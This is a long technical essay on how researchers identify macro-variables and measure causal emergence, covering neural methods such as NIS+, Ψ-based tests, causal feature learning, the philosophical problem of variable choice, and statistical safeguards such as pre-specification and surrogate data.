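The encoder uses a reversible rule to transform the measurements into an equal number of new values, then keeps the first few as V and discards the rest. A second network, the *macro-dynamics*, predicts V's next value from its current one. The decoder replaces the discarded values with random noise and runs the encoder's rule backwards to get a prediction for every part.

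The network is trained to maximize EI in the macro-dynamics while keeping the average error in predicting the parts below 0.3 standard deviations. Without this limit, V could reach a high EI by leaving out most of the system.

EI requires every value of V to be equally common, but in recordings some values are rarer than others, so the method gives the rare ones more weight. It also trains a network to infer V's present value from its next one. The more accurate its inferences, the more information the two values share.

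NIS+ limits the error in predicting the parts, whereas the methods based on Ψ and closure require V to predict only its own future. In the three-bit parity system, no V can predict any single bit. The average error for each bit is at least 0.5, and the standard deviation of a fair bit is also 0.5, so the relative error is at least 1 for every possible V. NIS+ therefore could not reliably identify parity under its own rule.

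Yang and colleagues divide EI by the number of dimensions in V and compare the result with the same measure for a network that keeps all the dimensions. As with Hoel's normalized EI, dividing by size favors small descriptions. The comparison also depends on how well both networks learn. If the full-size network trains badly, its EI is too low, and the smaller network's gain over it looks like emergence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that insufficient training can lead to a wrong conclusion.

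On a simulated epidemic with two known macro-variables hidden in four noisy measurements, NIS+ learned dynamics that closely matched the true ones, and it predicted better than the alternatives tested. These experiments used a noise level of 0.03, though the paper's own analysis treats measurements of emergence as unreliable when the noise exceeds about 0.01.

### Flocks, patterns and films

The flocking test used 16 simulated birds, each with a position and a velocity, for 64 numbers in total. Yang and colleagues split the birds into two groups of eight and made each group turn in a different direction. They tried seven sizes of V, from 64 dimensions down to one, and eight dimensions scored highest. The decoded predictions followed the two groups for 50 steps, most closely at the start.

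Yang and colleagues interpreted V using *integrated gradients*, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to an output. Four dimensions of V depended mainly on the first group of birds and four on the second. Eight numbers are enough to record each group's average position and velocity, but V depended only weakly on velocities, and each dimension relied mainly on two position coordinates. The researchers say that V captures the groups' average behaviour, but the contributions fit equally well with V tracking a few representative birds.

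Random turning by the birds reduced the measured emergence, while random error in the recorded positions increased it until the predictions became too poor to use. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that coarse-graining can filter out measurement error but not randomness in the flock itself. The result also means that less accurate recording can make the same flock appear more emergent.

In the Game of Life, the encoder merged 3×3 blocks of cells over two time steps, so 648 cell values became 36. NIS+ found emergence for eight kinds of starting pattern but not for random boards. Gliders scored lowest because they were rare in the training data. After training on boards with two gliders, the network could also predict boards that had three.

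Yang and colleagues also calculated Ψ for the learned variables. It was far below zero for the flock and never positive in the Game of Life, and they conclude that their measure is better at identifying emergence. This comparison is not very informative, because they trained V to raise EI rather than Ψ, and a negative Ψ is inconclusive. They suggest two explanations for the flock result, redundancy among the birds and the large size of the position coordinates. Redundancy could lower Ψ itself, but the size of the coordinates could only have affected the estimate of Ψ, because mutual information does not depend on the units of measurement.

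The fMRI test used scans of 830 people watching the same film clip, reduced to 100 brain regions, with 800 people for training and the other 30 for testing. A macro-variable consisting of a single number had the highest EI, and the visual regions contributed most to it. This is sensible, but many other summaries of scans of people watching a film would probably also draw on the visual regions.

Predictions over many steps were better with 27 dimensions than with one, but the 27-dimensional V showed no emergence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the better predictions came from overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of the training data, but they measured the prediction errors on the test group, where overfitting normally makes predictions worse. The preference for one dimension therefore comes from the EI score, not from predictive accuracy.

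In 50 people at rest, seven dimensions scored highest. The brain atlas also divides the brain into seven systems, but Yang and colleagues found no one-to-one match between the systems and the dimensions.

### What a person still fixed

Yang and colleagues suggest that NIS+ could help settle whether emergence depends on the observer, because a machine that maximises EI is an objective observer. Researchers using either learned method don't have to name V, but they still have to make many other decisions.

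| Choice | McSharry and colleagues | NIS+ |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Six bits, 225 cells, 64 electrodes or 100 brain regions, for example | Four epidemic measurements, 64 bird coordinates, 648 cell values or 100 brain regions |
| Lag | One recorded step | One step, or a block of two steps in the Game of Life |
| Dimensions of V | One for the bits, three for the brain data | Two for the epidemic, 36 for the Game of Life; elsewhere, the best-scoring size from a preset list |
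| Architecture | Skip connections for the macaque, image-processing layers for the Game of Life | A reversible encoder, with hand-set blocks for the Game of Life |
| Objective | Ψ, sometimes without its self-prediction term, plus a penalty for repeating an earlier variable | EI per dimension, with a chosen weight on prediction error |
| Stopping rule | A set number of training rounds, then a positive corrected Ψ | A set number of training rounds and an error below 0.3 |

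Researchers made some of these choices in response to earlier results. McSharry and colleagues changed the encoder after the first version failed on the macaque data. Yang and colleagues chose the 0.3 limit after seeing how errors grew with noise. When they repeated the fMRI analysis with a different brain atlas, they halved the weight on prediction error because the original weight produced the same prediction for every region. Such adjustments are normal in machine learning, but they make a positive score easier to obtain, and searching for a high value already inflates the score.

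### Repeated runs and the meaning of V

Even on the six-bit system, training did not always find the same variable. When McSharry and colleagues trained the encoder repeatedly without the penalty for repeating an earlier variable, it found one variable in 91% of runs and the parity of all six bits in the other 9%. They label the more common variable the "extra bit", their name for the sixth bit, but they probably meant the parity of the first five, since they describe both results as emergent. If so, the 9% of runs that found the six-bit parity settled on a variable with a lower Ψ than the best available.

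Training with the penalty on the macaque data produced a second variable that was almost independent of the first. Its corrected Ψ was also positive, so at least two variables in the same recordings pass the test.

Comparing runs is difficult because recoding V one-to-one leaves Ψ unchanged. One run could represent even and odd parity as 0 and 1 and another as 5 and −3, and a three-dimensional V can spread the same information across its dimensions in endless ways. For the fMRI data, Yang and colleagues give the average and spread of the NIS+ score over ten repeats. These figures indicate how stable the score is, but ten different variables could have similar scores.

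Researchers could interpret a learned variable mainly when they already had a quantity in mind. McSharry and colleagues could look for parity because they had built it into the data, and for the glider's shape because the Game of Life is well understood. They offer no such interpretation of the variables learned from brain recordings. The contribution maps used with NIS+ do not require a named quantity, but they show only which parts of the system influence V, not what V computes from them. In the six-bit system, a map would highlight the same five bits whether V was their parity or the number of ones among them. Yang and colleagues list interpreting their networks as an unsolved problem.

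### Testing a learned variable on different data

A learned variable is more convincing if it still passes the test on data not used in training. *Causal Emergent Representation Learning Under Distribution Shift in Critical Care Time Series* (2025) applies this idea to hospital records. It calls emergence "perceived" if the model finds an emergent pattern in data like its training data, and "true" if the pattern persists in data from a different source. A companion paper, *Perceived vs. True Emergence* (2025), requires a positive Ψ for both. The researchers trained on each of two large critical-care databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and tested on the other, using 63 variables matched between them. They report both kinds of emergence.

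Passing the test in the second database is good evidence that V's score was not an accident of the first. Calling V "true" is still a strong claim, because an encoder can compute a smooth but clinically meaningless variable that has a positive Ψ in both databases. The test also keeps the encoder fixed, so it does not show whether training separately on the two databases would produce the same V.

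Rajpal and Goodman's July 2026 paper, *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, uses Ψ to study a variable that a network learned for another purpose. They trained a network to predict the next values of ten input signals generated from a hidden three-dimensional system, such as the chaotic Lorenz equations. The network had 500 units with fixed random connections (a *reservoir*), followed by a narrow trained layer. The parts were the 500 units, and V was a three-dimensional summary of the narrow layer. The training did not reward a high Ψ, so no encoder was being optimized to exploit flaws in the measure.

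Rajpal and Goodman note that Ψ can be negative in systems with many parts, so they divided each value by the absolute value of Ψ after the first round of training and tracked how the result changed. If Ψ started at −200 and rose to −100, the score would go from −1 to −0.5. This makes it easy to compare the direction of change across networks, but not its size, since a rise from −20 to −10 would give the same scores.

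Ψ fell early in training, reached a minimum and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. Ψ ended higher on harder tasks. Rajpal and Goodman analysed the two parts of Ψ separately and found that networks had lower prediction errors when V predicted itself well. For a given level of self-prediction, errors were also lower when the individual units carried less information about V's future. This pattern held for the systems used in training and for three that were not. Rajpal and Goodman say it remains unclear whether generalisation requires an emergent representation.

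In recordings from eight rats learning a maze, Ψ changed similarly over eight sessions in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. V came from a network trained to predict each rat's position and speed. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) extends the tracking of emergence during learning to reinforcement-learning agents.

These results depend on an estimator that detects only linear relationships, and V consists of weighted sums of the units' activity. This approach would miss parity if applied directly to the three-bit parity system, because no bit there has a linear relationship with a later one, so every weighted sum of the bits would have a Ψ of zero. V also has three dimensions by choice, which matches the size of the hidden systems in the simulations. Knowing the hidden system made V easier to interpret than most learned variables, since Rajpal and Goodman could compare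 the two directly. They found that V and the hidden system became more similar as they widened the trained layer, up to ten units.

In their follow-up, Rajpal and Goodman asked whether different networks arrive at the same representation. They trained networks with 100 different settings, varying properties such as how strongly the reservoir responds to its input. They then calculated a score that is 1 if V's match to the hidden system gives no information about the settings, and 0 if it gives as much as the raw activity of the units does. The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training. It also rose to about 0.85 in control networks trained on scrambled targets, so much of the increase did not depend on learning the task.

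This is the most direct test of repeatability in this group of studies, but it compares only how much information each V contains about the hidden system. Two networks that captured different aspects of the system equally well would get the same score. The test also requires the hidden system to be known, and it rarely is when someone needs a method to find the macro-variable.

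## Whether any search can remove the choice

An analyst who trains a network to find V still chooses the parts, the lag, the size of V and the training score. The other automatic methods leave similar decisions to the analyst, which suggests that all such methods require choices that the data do not determine.

"Data" here includes any number of recordings and experiments. Limited computing time is only a practical difficulty. Nobody can score all 10²⁶ groupings of 32 states, but a fast enough computer could, and someone would still have to choose which score it calculates.

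None of the papers discussed so far proves the general claim. Rizi (2026) writes in *What is emergence, after all?* that "there is no universal recipe" for finding the right macroscopic variables, but he offers this as a remark about scientific practice and does not prove it.

A poor choice of what to record can make every search fail. Someone who records only the first two bits of the three-bit parity system sees only fair coin flips, so no method can tell from the recording, however long it runs, whether a third bit completes a persistent parity. This example proves only a narrow version of the claim that no search can remove the choice, and the general claim needs broader arguments.

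### Objectives that disagree

1. A search returns one variable instead of another because it applies a rule for scoring or filtering candidates.
2. Reasonable rules return different variables for the same system, even when the analyst knows every transition probability.
3. The transition probabilities are the same whichever rule the analyst applies, so they cannot show which rule is right.
4. Therefore, something other than the data helps to determine which variable the search returns.

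The first premise is close to a definition of a search. Hoel's own work supports the second. In his system with two blocks of four states, the blocks and the individual states have the same plain EI, but the blocks have a higher normalised EI. So the disagreement occurs within a single school as well as between rival ones.

The third premise is true, but there are other grounds for preferring a rule. Hoel normalised EI partly because the plain version missed these blocks. Researchers often choose between definitions this way, by checking them against cases where the answer seems clear. This takes judgement, but they can exercise it openly and then apply the same rule to every system.

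Another reply is that agreement between rules counts as evidence. Parity has the highest normalised EI of any grouping, it matches the system's causal states, and the synergistic-channel method returns it. These rules require quite different things, so getting the same variable from all three would give an analyst more reason to trust it than getting it from one.

However, agreement can only test the assumptions on which the methods differ. All three calculations use the same eight recorded states and the same one-step lag, so their agreement is no evidence that either was a good choice. Parity is also an easy case, because it appears directly in the rule that drives the system.

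### Changing the description of the parts

1. Some measures compare V with the parts one at a time, so their results depend on which variables count as parts.
2. An analyst can re-describe the system, without losing information, in a way that changes whether V passes.
3. The data fit both descriptions equally well.
4. Therefore, the data do not settle whether V is emergent in the sense of these measures.

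For example, the parity system's emergence capacity drops to zero when parity replaces the first bit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* raised a difficulty that applies to the reply that the original bits are the real parts and parity is an artificial combination of them.

An object is *grue* if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis implies that the unobserved emeralds are blue. Goodman's problem is to explain why we should expect them to be green.

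Grue may seem artificial to an English speaker because its definition mentions observation, but green would seem artificial for the same reason to someone who grew up with the words grue and *bleen*. Bleen describes things that are observed and blue, or unobserved and green. That speaker would define green as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen".

Parity and the first bit are related in the same way. Parity is 1 if the three bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, so an engineer who records the bits can calculate it. An engineer who instead records parity, the second bit and the third bit can calculate the first bit by applying the same rule to those three values. For example, the state 110 is then recorded as 0, 1, 0, which contains one 1, so the first bit is 1. In each description, the variable left out is a collective property of the three recorded variables.

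The problem also arises for causal models. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, starts from Peter Spirtes's demonstration that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. For example, suppose two cups of coffee cool independently, one keeping 90% of its excess temperature above the room's each minute and the other keeping 50%. If S is the sum of their excess temperatures and D is the difference, then a minute later the sum is 0.7S + 0.2D and the difference is 0.2S + 0.7D. This description is as exact as the first, but each of its variables influences the other.

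Eberhardt extends Spirtes's result to a general class of linear models. He says he doesn't know whether it holds when the noise is redrawn at every time step, as it is in the systems Barnett and Seth search.

The *ugly duckling theorem*, which Satosi Watanabe published in the 1960s, is a related result about similarity. If we measure how alike two things are by counting the properties they share, and treat every possible set of things as a property, then all pairs of distinct things are equally alike. An ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. In the parity system, the eight states form 256 sets. Any two states belong together to 64 of these, because each of the other six states can be in or out (2⁶ = 64), so 000 shares as many properties with 111 as it does with 011.

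The same is true of groupings. Each pair of the eight states shares a group in 877 of the 4,140 possible groupings. Counting alone gives no reason to merge one pair instead of another, so a search has to give some properties more weight than others.

Those weights can come from the transition table, because states 000 and 011 have the same probabilities of leading to each next state, while 000 and 111 do not. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the analyst must supply them.

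Suppose a search uses only the transition probabilities, ignores the names of the states and returns a single grouping. Swapping two states of the same parity leaves the transition table unchanged, as does exchanging all the even states for the odd ones, so the search must return a grouping that these changes also leave intact. Only three of the 4,140 possible groupings qualify: eight separate states, parity, and one group that contains everything. Grouping by the number of ones doesn't qualify, because it depends on which state is called 111. The table's symmetry therefore narrows the choice to three groupings before anyone chooses parts or a score.

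In Hoel's system of eight states, each of which leads back to itself, every rearrangement of the states leaves the table unchanged. By the same argument, a search of this kind can return only the eight separate states or a single group of all eight. It cannot single out any division into two groups of four, although every such division is closed. This limit applies only to systems with that much symmetry.

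Physical facts outside the table can also favour one description. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) describes a popular answer to Goodman, that a green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. The equivalent question for the parity system is what else changes when someone flips the second bit. If each bit has its own wire, the first bit stays the same and the parity changes. If the device instead stored parity on its own wire, the parity would stay the same and the first bit would change.

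Location can also matter in choosing a macro-variable. Rizi calls temperature a local property because its value at a point depends only on nearby particles. A researcher could reasonably exclude an average over particles scattered at random through a room because it isn't local. Barnett and Seth generally allow only coarse-grainings that preserve whatever structure the state space has, such as distances or linear relationships.

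These are good grounds for a choice when they exist, but they don't always settle it. Someone can heat one coffee cup and leave the other alone, or heat both equally, which raises the sum of their temperatures without changing the difference. The first intervention is simpler, but both are possible.

### Winners that nobody wants

1. If a search has no restrictions, variables that nobody would accept can score at least as well as useful ones.
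2. The search has no information about the candidates except their scores.
3. Therefore, someone has to add a restriction that the scores do not provide.

A macro-variable that is the complete state of the parts reaches the full emergence capacity, and a constant macro-variable has zero dynamical dependence. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore give the extreme case of lumping every state into one "macrostate" and correctly predicting that the system will remain in it.

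One solution is to accept only the causal states. This rules out grouping everything into a single macrostate whenever the past helps to predict the recordings. The restriction is still a choice, but the same definition applies to a gas, a flock or a brain, and researchers can adopt it without first looking at the candidate macro-variables.

Philosophers have looked for a similar filter to decide which higher-level things are real. Franklin and Robertson (2024), in *Emerging into the rainforest*, want to admit viruses but exclude the "trout-turkey", an object made of one trout and one turkey. They require an emergent entity to take part in novel relationships that *screen off* lower-level details, which means that those details matter only until one knows the higher-level facts.

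The condition that the details must matter at the start usefully rules out a constant and the first bit of the parity system as macro-variables, because nothing about the parts helps to predict either. It still admits both parity and the number of ones.

The macro-variable that a search selects may summarize the system accurately even if nobody can interpret it. An analyst who needs to explain the variable has a good reason to exclude it, but that reason comes from the analyst's purpose, not from a fault in the search.

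### A unique variable for a chosen cause and effect

The most developed attempt to derive macro-variables from data is *causal feature learning*, which Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, designed for researchers who have detailed measurements but don't know which features matter. The analyst chooses what to measure as the cause and what to measure as the effect. The rest of the definition has three steps:

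1. For each state of the cause, find the probability of every state of the effect when an experimenter puts the cause into that state.
2. Group the states of the cause that give identical probabilities.
3. Group the states of the effect that are equally likely as each other, whatever the experimenter does.

In the parity system, let the cause be the present state of all three bits and the effect be the next state.

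| Present state | Probability of each even next state | Probability of each odd next state |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101 or 110 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| 001, 010, 100 or 111 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The method puts the even states in one group and the odd states in another, for both the cause and the effect. These groups match the system's causal states.

If the analyst instead takes the next value of the first bit as the effect, every present state gives a probability of 0.5. All eight states then fall into one group, and the method finds no macro-level cause. In the variant system, where parity sets the next value of the first bit, the states group by parity again. The answer depends on which effect the analyst chooses, but it is unique for each effect.

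The answer is unique because two states match only when their probabilities are identical. If state A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so this rule can group the states in only one way. Chalupka and colleagues prove that this grouping is the coarsest one that loses no information about what interventions do. Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, calls it a "privileged level of aggregation".

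The rule also avoids variables with no definite effect. Eberhardt's example is total cholesterol, which combines two types, HDL and LDL. If the two have opposite effects on heart disease, raising the total has no definite effect, because the result depends on which type increases. If they have the same effect, the total is a legitimate cause.

Experiments matter because observation can suggest distinctions that make no causal difference. In another of Eberhardt's examples, images can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and a hidden factor influences both the images and the behaviour of the people who see them. When the images and responses are only observed, the probability of a given response is 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0, depending on the image. When an experimenter chooses the image, the probability is either 0.83 or 0.17, because only the horizontal bar affects the behaviour.

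Chalupka and colleagues prove that the causal groups are almost always (in a technical sense) mergers of the groups found by observation, so a few experiments are enough to find out which distinctions to drop. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), an earlier paper in the series, includes exceptions. In one table of probabilities, the observational groups are coarser than the causal ones, and in another, neither set of groups is a merger of the other.

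A test of causal feature learning used 10,000 images of bars and a simulated population of 100 neurons. Half the neurons responded to the bars. The other half fell into a conspicuous rhythm 50% of the time, regardless of the image. An ordinary clustering of the neural activity would have split the true groups according to that rhythm, but causal feature learning was unaffected by it and recovered the four causes and four effects built into the simulation.

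Uniqueness holds only for the exact probabilities, and estimated probabilities never match each other exactly. The procedure therefore merges groups whose probabilities are similar, and Chalupka and colleagues say this final step is best done by hand in practice. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) also assumes a finite number of macro-states and probabilities that vary smoothly apart from some jumps. These are practical limits, and more data would reduce the need for judgement about which estimates match.

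More data wouldn't guarantee a useful variable. Chalupka and colleagues accept that the groups may be barely coarser than the original measurements, or no coarser at all, in which case the unique answer is the full list of states.

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that exact matching can also produce the wrong groups. Their example uses invented probabilities for people's age at death if an intervention sets what they smoke.

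| Smokes | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

Causal feature learning keeps the two kinds of smoker separate because they differ slightly, although "smoker" would be the sensible category for most purposes. It merges death before 50 with death at 90 or later because their columns are identical.

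Kinney and Watson propose adding the payoff a decision-maker assigns to each outcome. Their version puts the options with the highest expected payoff in one group and all the others in a second. With their example payoffs, not smoking has an expected payoff of about 1,947, smoking Marlboro about 1,772 and smoking another brand about 1,729, so the two smoking options are grouped together. Early and late death stay separate because they have different payoffs.

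This fixes the example, but the groups now depend heavily on the payoffs. If every payoff for Marlboro rises by 200, Marlboro becomes the best option at about 1,972. The method then groups smokers of other brands with non-smokers, even though the probabilities of death haven't changed. This grouping may be right for someone who only wants to know what to choose, but it would be a poor one for a doctor.

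### Relative to a question, or arbitrary

Kinney and Watson treat dependence on a purpose as something a method should include. Shalizi and Moore had already defended a similar position for physics. In their account, the observer chooses what to record and predict, and the system's dynamics then determine the causal states.

The data can even correct the observer's first choice. Some liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped molecules with interchangeable ends. An observer who recorded each molecule's direction as an arrow would find that chance determined which end got the arrowhead, and the causal states would merge opposite arrows. The data can also show that the observer has recorded too little. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on earlier fields, so an observer who records only the current field has to add the history or the magnetisation.

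Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions", and different questions can lead to different variables for the same gas. Someone predicting local densities needs to know local densities, while someone predicting only their total can use far less detail. The timescale also matters. Shalizi and Moore calculate that specifying the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) help to predict it a millisecond later. If someone checks a litre of gas only once a year, its earlier pressure and energy have no predictive value.

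That may go too far, because some variables are useful for a wide range of questions. Shalizi and Moore themselves ask why temperature is a good macro-variable for almost everything, and say they know of no explanation. An explanation might provide physical grounds for preferring some questions to others.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar view in "Real Patterns" (1991), where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, even if the description has to allow for errors. Two observers may accept different amounts of error and so use different patterns, without either being wrong. In the parity system, the rules "parity stays the same" and "majority stays the same" both shorten a record of the variable they describe, but the parity rule shortens it far more. The rule "the first bit stays the same" doesn't shorten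 a record of the first bit at all, whatever the observer's interests.

So a variable can be relative to a question without being arbitrary. A choice is part of the question if two people asking it would have to choose the same way, and arbitrary if they could choose differently and get different variables. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong applies a related idea to interventions and counts one as well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined. For example, raising total cholesterol may have no definite effect on heart disease, but it has a definite effect on a blood test that measures the total.

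| Choice | Status |
|---|---|
| What to record, what to predict and how far ahead | Part of the question |
| How much predictive information V may lose | Part of the question if the analyst can say what an error would cost |
| Plain or normalised EI | Arbitrary unless the analyst has a reason to value small descriptions |
| The parts used to compute Ψ | Arbitrary unless physical facts or the question single them out |
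| The random starting point of a neural network | Arbitrary |

*The problem of variable choice* (2016) starts from the same middle position, that causal conclusions depend on the variables a researcher uses, but some choices are better than others.

On this basis, the argument from competing objectives holds where two rules are meant to answer the same question, as plain and normalised EI are, but is much weaker where the rules answer different questions. The argument from re-description holds against Ψ and the emergence capacity when nothing outside the data favours one set of parts. It doesn't apply to causal states, dynamical dependence or causal feature learning, whose results stay the same under any lossless relabelling, though all three still depend on what the observer records. The argument from unwanted winners shows that a search needs restrictions, but the analyst can set them in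 advance for every system.

The general claim therefore fits every method described so far but remains unproved. It does not support the stronger view that the analyst effectively decides the answer, because the exact causal states are fixed once someone has chosen what to record and predict.

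## Naming candidates in advance and testing them fairly

Even if researchers settled the philosophical arguments and agreed on one scoring rule, a search using that rule could mislead them. Every score computed from a recording depends partly on chance, and a search favors the candidates whose scores chance raised the most. Researchers can keep this bias out of the result through *pre-specification*, which means writing down the macro-variable, or a finite list of candidates, before seeing the data that will test it.

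### How much luck can add

If a macro-variable is pure noise, like a fair coin flipped at every step, its present value gives no information about its next one, so I(V; V′) is zero. But an estimate from a recording will almost always be above zero, because it can't be negative and the four possible pairs of successive flips almost never occur in perfectly balanced numbers.

Lizier (2014), in *JIDT*, the guide to a software toolkit for these calculations, gives the distribution of such estimates. For two unrelated variables with a and b possible values and N samples, the estimate in bits approximately follows

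chi-squared with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom, divided by 2N ln 2

When each variable has two values, there is one degree of freedom, so chi-squared is the square of a standard normal variable. With 1,000 samples, the divisor is 2 × 1,000 × 0.693 = 1,386.

Chi-squared with one degree of freedom averages 1, so the average estimate is 1 ÷ 1,386, or about 0.0007 bits. For the best of 1,000 independent candidates, we use 10.8, the value that chi-squared exceeds about once in 1,000 draws. This gives 10.8 ÷ 1,386, or about 0.008 bits. The best candidate therefore scores about eleven times the average, even though it is no more meaningful than the others.

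An analyst can allow for this by raising the score a candidate must reach, but doing so also makes real but weak variables easier to miss. The table assumes 1,000 samples. Its last column gives the chance of detecting a variable that truly carries 0.005 bits about its own future.

| Candidates tried | Median of the best noise score (bits) | Score needed for a 5% overall risk of a false alarm (bits) | Chance of detecting the real variable |
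|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0057 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.0053 | 0.0087 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.0083 | 0.0119 | 8% |

Researchers will usually detect the right variable if they name it beforehand, but if they find it among 1,000 candidates, they will usually have to dismiss it as possible luck.

Ψ behaves differently because it subtracts a term for each part, and each of those estimates is also too high. With ten two-valued parts and a two-valued V, the estimate of Ψ for pure noise averages (1 − 10) × 0.0007, or about −0.0065 bits, which makes false positives rarer. But if the errors in the eleven estimates are independent, about 1% of noise candidates still score above zero. A search through 1,000 noise candidates would find about ten above zero, and the best would score about 0.003 bits.

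The bias can also be positive. If V has 16 values and each of the ten parts still has two, the self-prediction term has 225 degrees of freedom and each part's term has 15. The average estimate of Ψ for noise is then (225 − 150) ÷ 1,386, or about +0.054 bits. This bias alone will raise the estimate of Ψ as an analyst tries versions of V with more values.

### The procedure

1. State the question. For a school of fish, it might be whether the school's position carries information about its own next position that no single fish carries.
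2. Fix the parts, the lag and the estimator, along with any processing of the raw data. With the fish schools, Sas and colleagues had mathematical reasons for correcting Ψ, but an analyst who had left the formula open could have reported either −0.01 or 0.98.
3. Write V as a rule that a computer can apply. "The centre of mass" sounds precise enough, but Sas and colleagues simulated their flock on a square 200 units wide whose opposite edges join. Two birds at positions 1 and 199 are neighbours there, yet their ordinary average is 100, on the far side of the square.
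4. Justify V from theory or earlier data. The centre of mass had already served as the candidate in simulated flocks before anyone applied it to these fish.
5. List the rival candidates and at least one control that is deliberately meaningless.
6. Set the threshold, both for how unlikely the score must be under chance and for how large it must be to matter.
7. Run the test on untouched data and compare the score with scores from altered copies of the recording.
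8. Correct for the number of candidates.
9. Report every candidate, including those that failed.

Researchers often leave out the meaningless control, but the three-bit parity system shows why it is useful. Suppose the named candidate is majority, which has a Ψ of 0.029 bits. With 1,000 samples, that is above every threshold in the table, so majority would pass as statistically significant. For a control, the analyst could split the eight states at random into two groups of four. Of the 35 possible splits, parity scores highest at 0.531 bits, 16 splits including majority score 0.029 bits, and 18 score zero. A random split therefore has nearly an even chance of scoring at least as high as majority.

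*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) illustrates some of these steps. In Riedl's guessing game, ten language-model agents learn only whether the sum of their guesses is too high or too low. The parts are the agents' guesses, each measured as a deviation from an equal share of the target. V is the group's error, which comes from the task because the feedback depends on it. Riedl chose a lag of one round because agents that all use the same strategy alternate between overshooting and undershooting.

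He then repeated the analysis with a rival V, the first principal component (the weighted sum of the guesses that varies most). He also varied the number of bins, the estimator and the redundancy formula. These checks show whether the result depends on one convenient setting.

Riedl also warns that short recordings inflate estimates of information. Some of his checks cut the games to 15 rounds, which leaves 14 transitions. Noise would then add about 0.05 bits to each information term on average, according to a chi-squared approximation that is rough for so few samples. With ten agents and no correction, Ψ would be about 0.46 bits too low. Riedl reduced this bias by sorting the guesses into just two bins and using an estimator that adds half a count to every category.

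### What to compare the score with

Because of these biases, it is better to compare the score with those of *surrogates*, which are altered copies of the recording, than with zero. To make each surrogate, the analyst removes the relationship under test and keeps as much else as possible. The analyst then recomputes V and its score for each copy. The p-value is the share of surrogates that score at least as high as the real recording. Most of the bias cancels because the surrogates are as long as the recording and their variables have the same number of values.

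Different alterations test different claims.

| Alteration | What it preserves | What a higher score in the real data suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Put the moments in random order, keeping each complete state intact | Every state the system visited | The order of events matters |
| Shift each part's series by a different amount of time | Each part's own pattern over time | Coordination between the parts matters |
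| Swap values among the parts within each moment | The total at each moment | It matters which part does what |

The first alteration is a weak test, because almost any slowly changing variable will pass it. The second is stricter. *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks* (2026) uses it for pairs of oscillators, because shifting one series breaks its alignment with the other but leaves its range of values and rhythm unchanged. Riedl used the second and third.

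Time shifts also deal with the two unconnected light switches, which get a high Ψ when V records whether they match. If the residents flip the switches now and then, shifting one recording against the other produces another pair of unrelated switches with about the same Ψ, so the real score does not stand out. In the parity system, the same shift leaves three unrelated series of coin flips, and Ψ falls to about zero. The comparison therefore distinguishes the two systems, even though Ψ is positive in both.

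### Recordings that drift

Ordinary surrogates can fail badly when the system changes during the recording. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this failure using learning agents that tried actions at random at first and gradually did so less. They paired agents from separate runs, so the true influence between them was zero, and tested 2,000 such pairs in each of two games for transfer entropy, the measure behind dynamical dependence. A sound test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm for about 5% of the pairs.

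| Comparison | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole series | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shift the series in time | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discard the early training, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

The false alarms arise because each agent's behaviour reveals roughly how far training has gone, which helps predict any other agent at the same stage. Papadopoulos and Psannis produced the same failure with simulated coin flips whose odds changed slowly. Shuffling within short blocks works better because behaviour changes little within each block, so the surrogates keep the overall trend.

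This doesn't fully solve the problem. With four learners in the social dilemma instead of one, the block method gave false alarms for 9.80% of pairs, and discarding the early training gave 8.20%. The tests also used transfer entropy, not Ψ. But drift inflates ordinary mutual information in the same way, so it can distort every term in Ψ. Ψ then comes out too high or too low depending on whether the drift affects V or the parts more.

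Papadopoulos and Psannis had predicted that time shifts would solve the problem. They kept their five hypotheses as originally written and reported that the results refuted this one and supported two others only in part. Without that record, a reader could easily assume that they had expected the block method to work best.

### Counting the candidates

Lizier recommends correcting for multiple comparisons whenever an analyst considers several tests together. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With ten candidates, each needs a p-value of 0.005 or less instead of 0.05. The thresholds in the first table were calculated this way. Another method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It is less strict and suits an analyst who wants a shortlist and can tolerate a few errors.

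Counting the tests honestly is the hard part. Four candidates tried at five lags with two estimators make 40 tests, even if the published paper describes only one. Versions the analyst dropped after seeing their scores also count.

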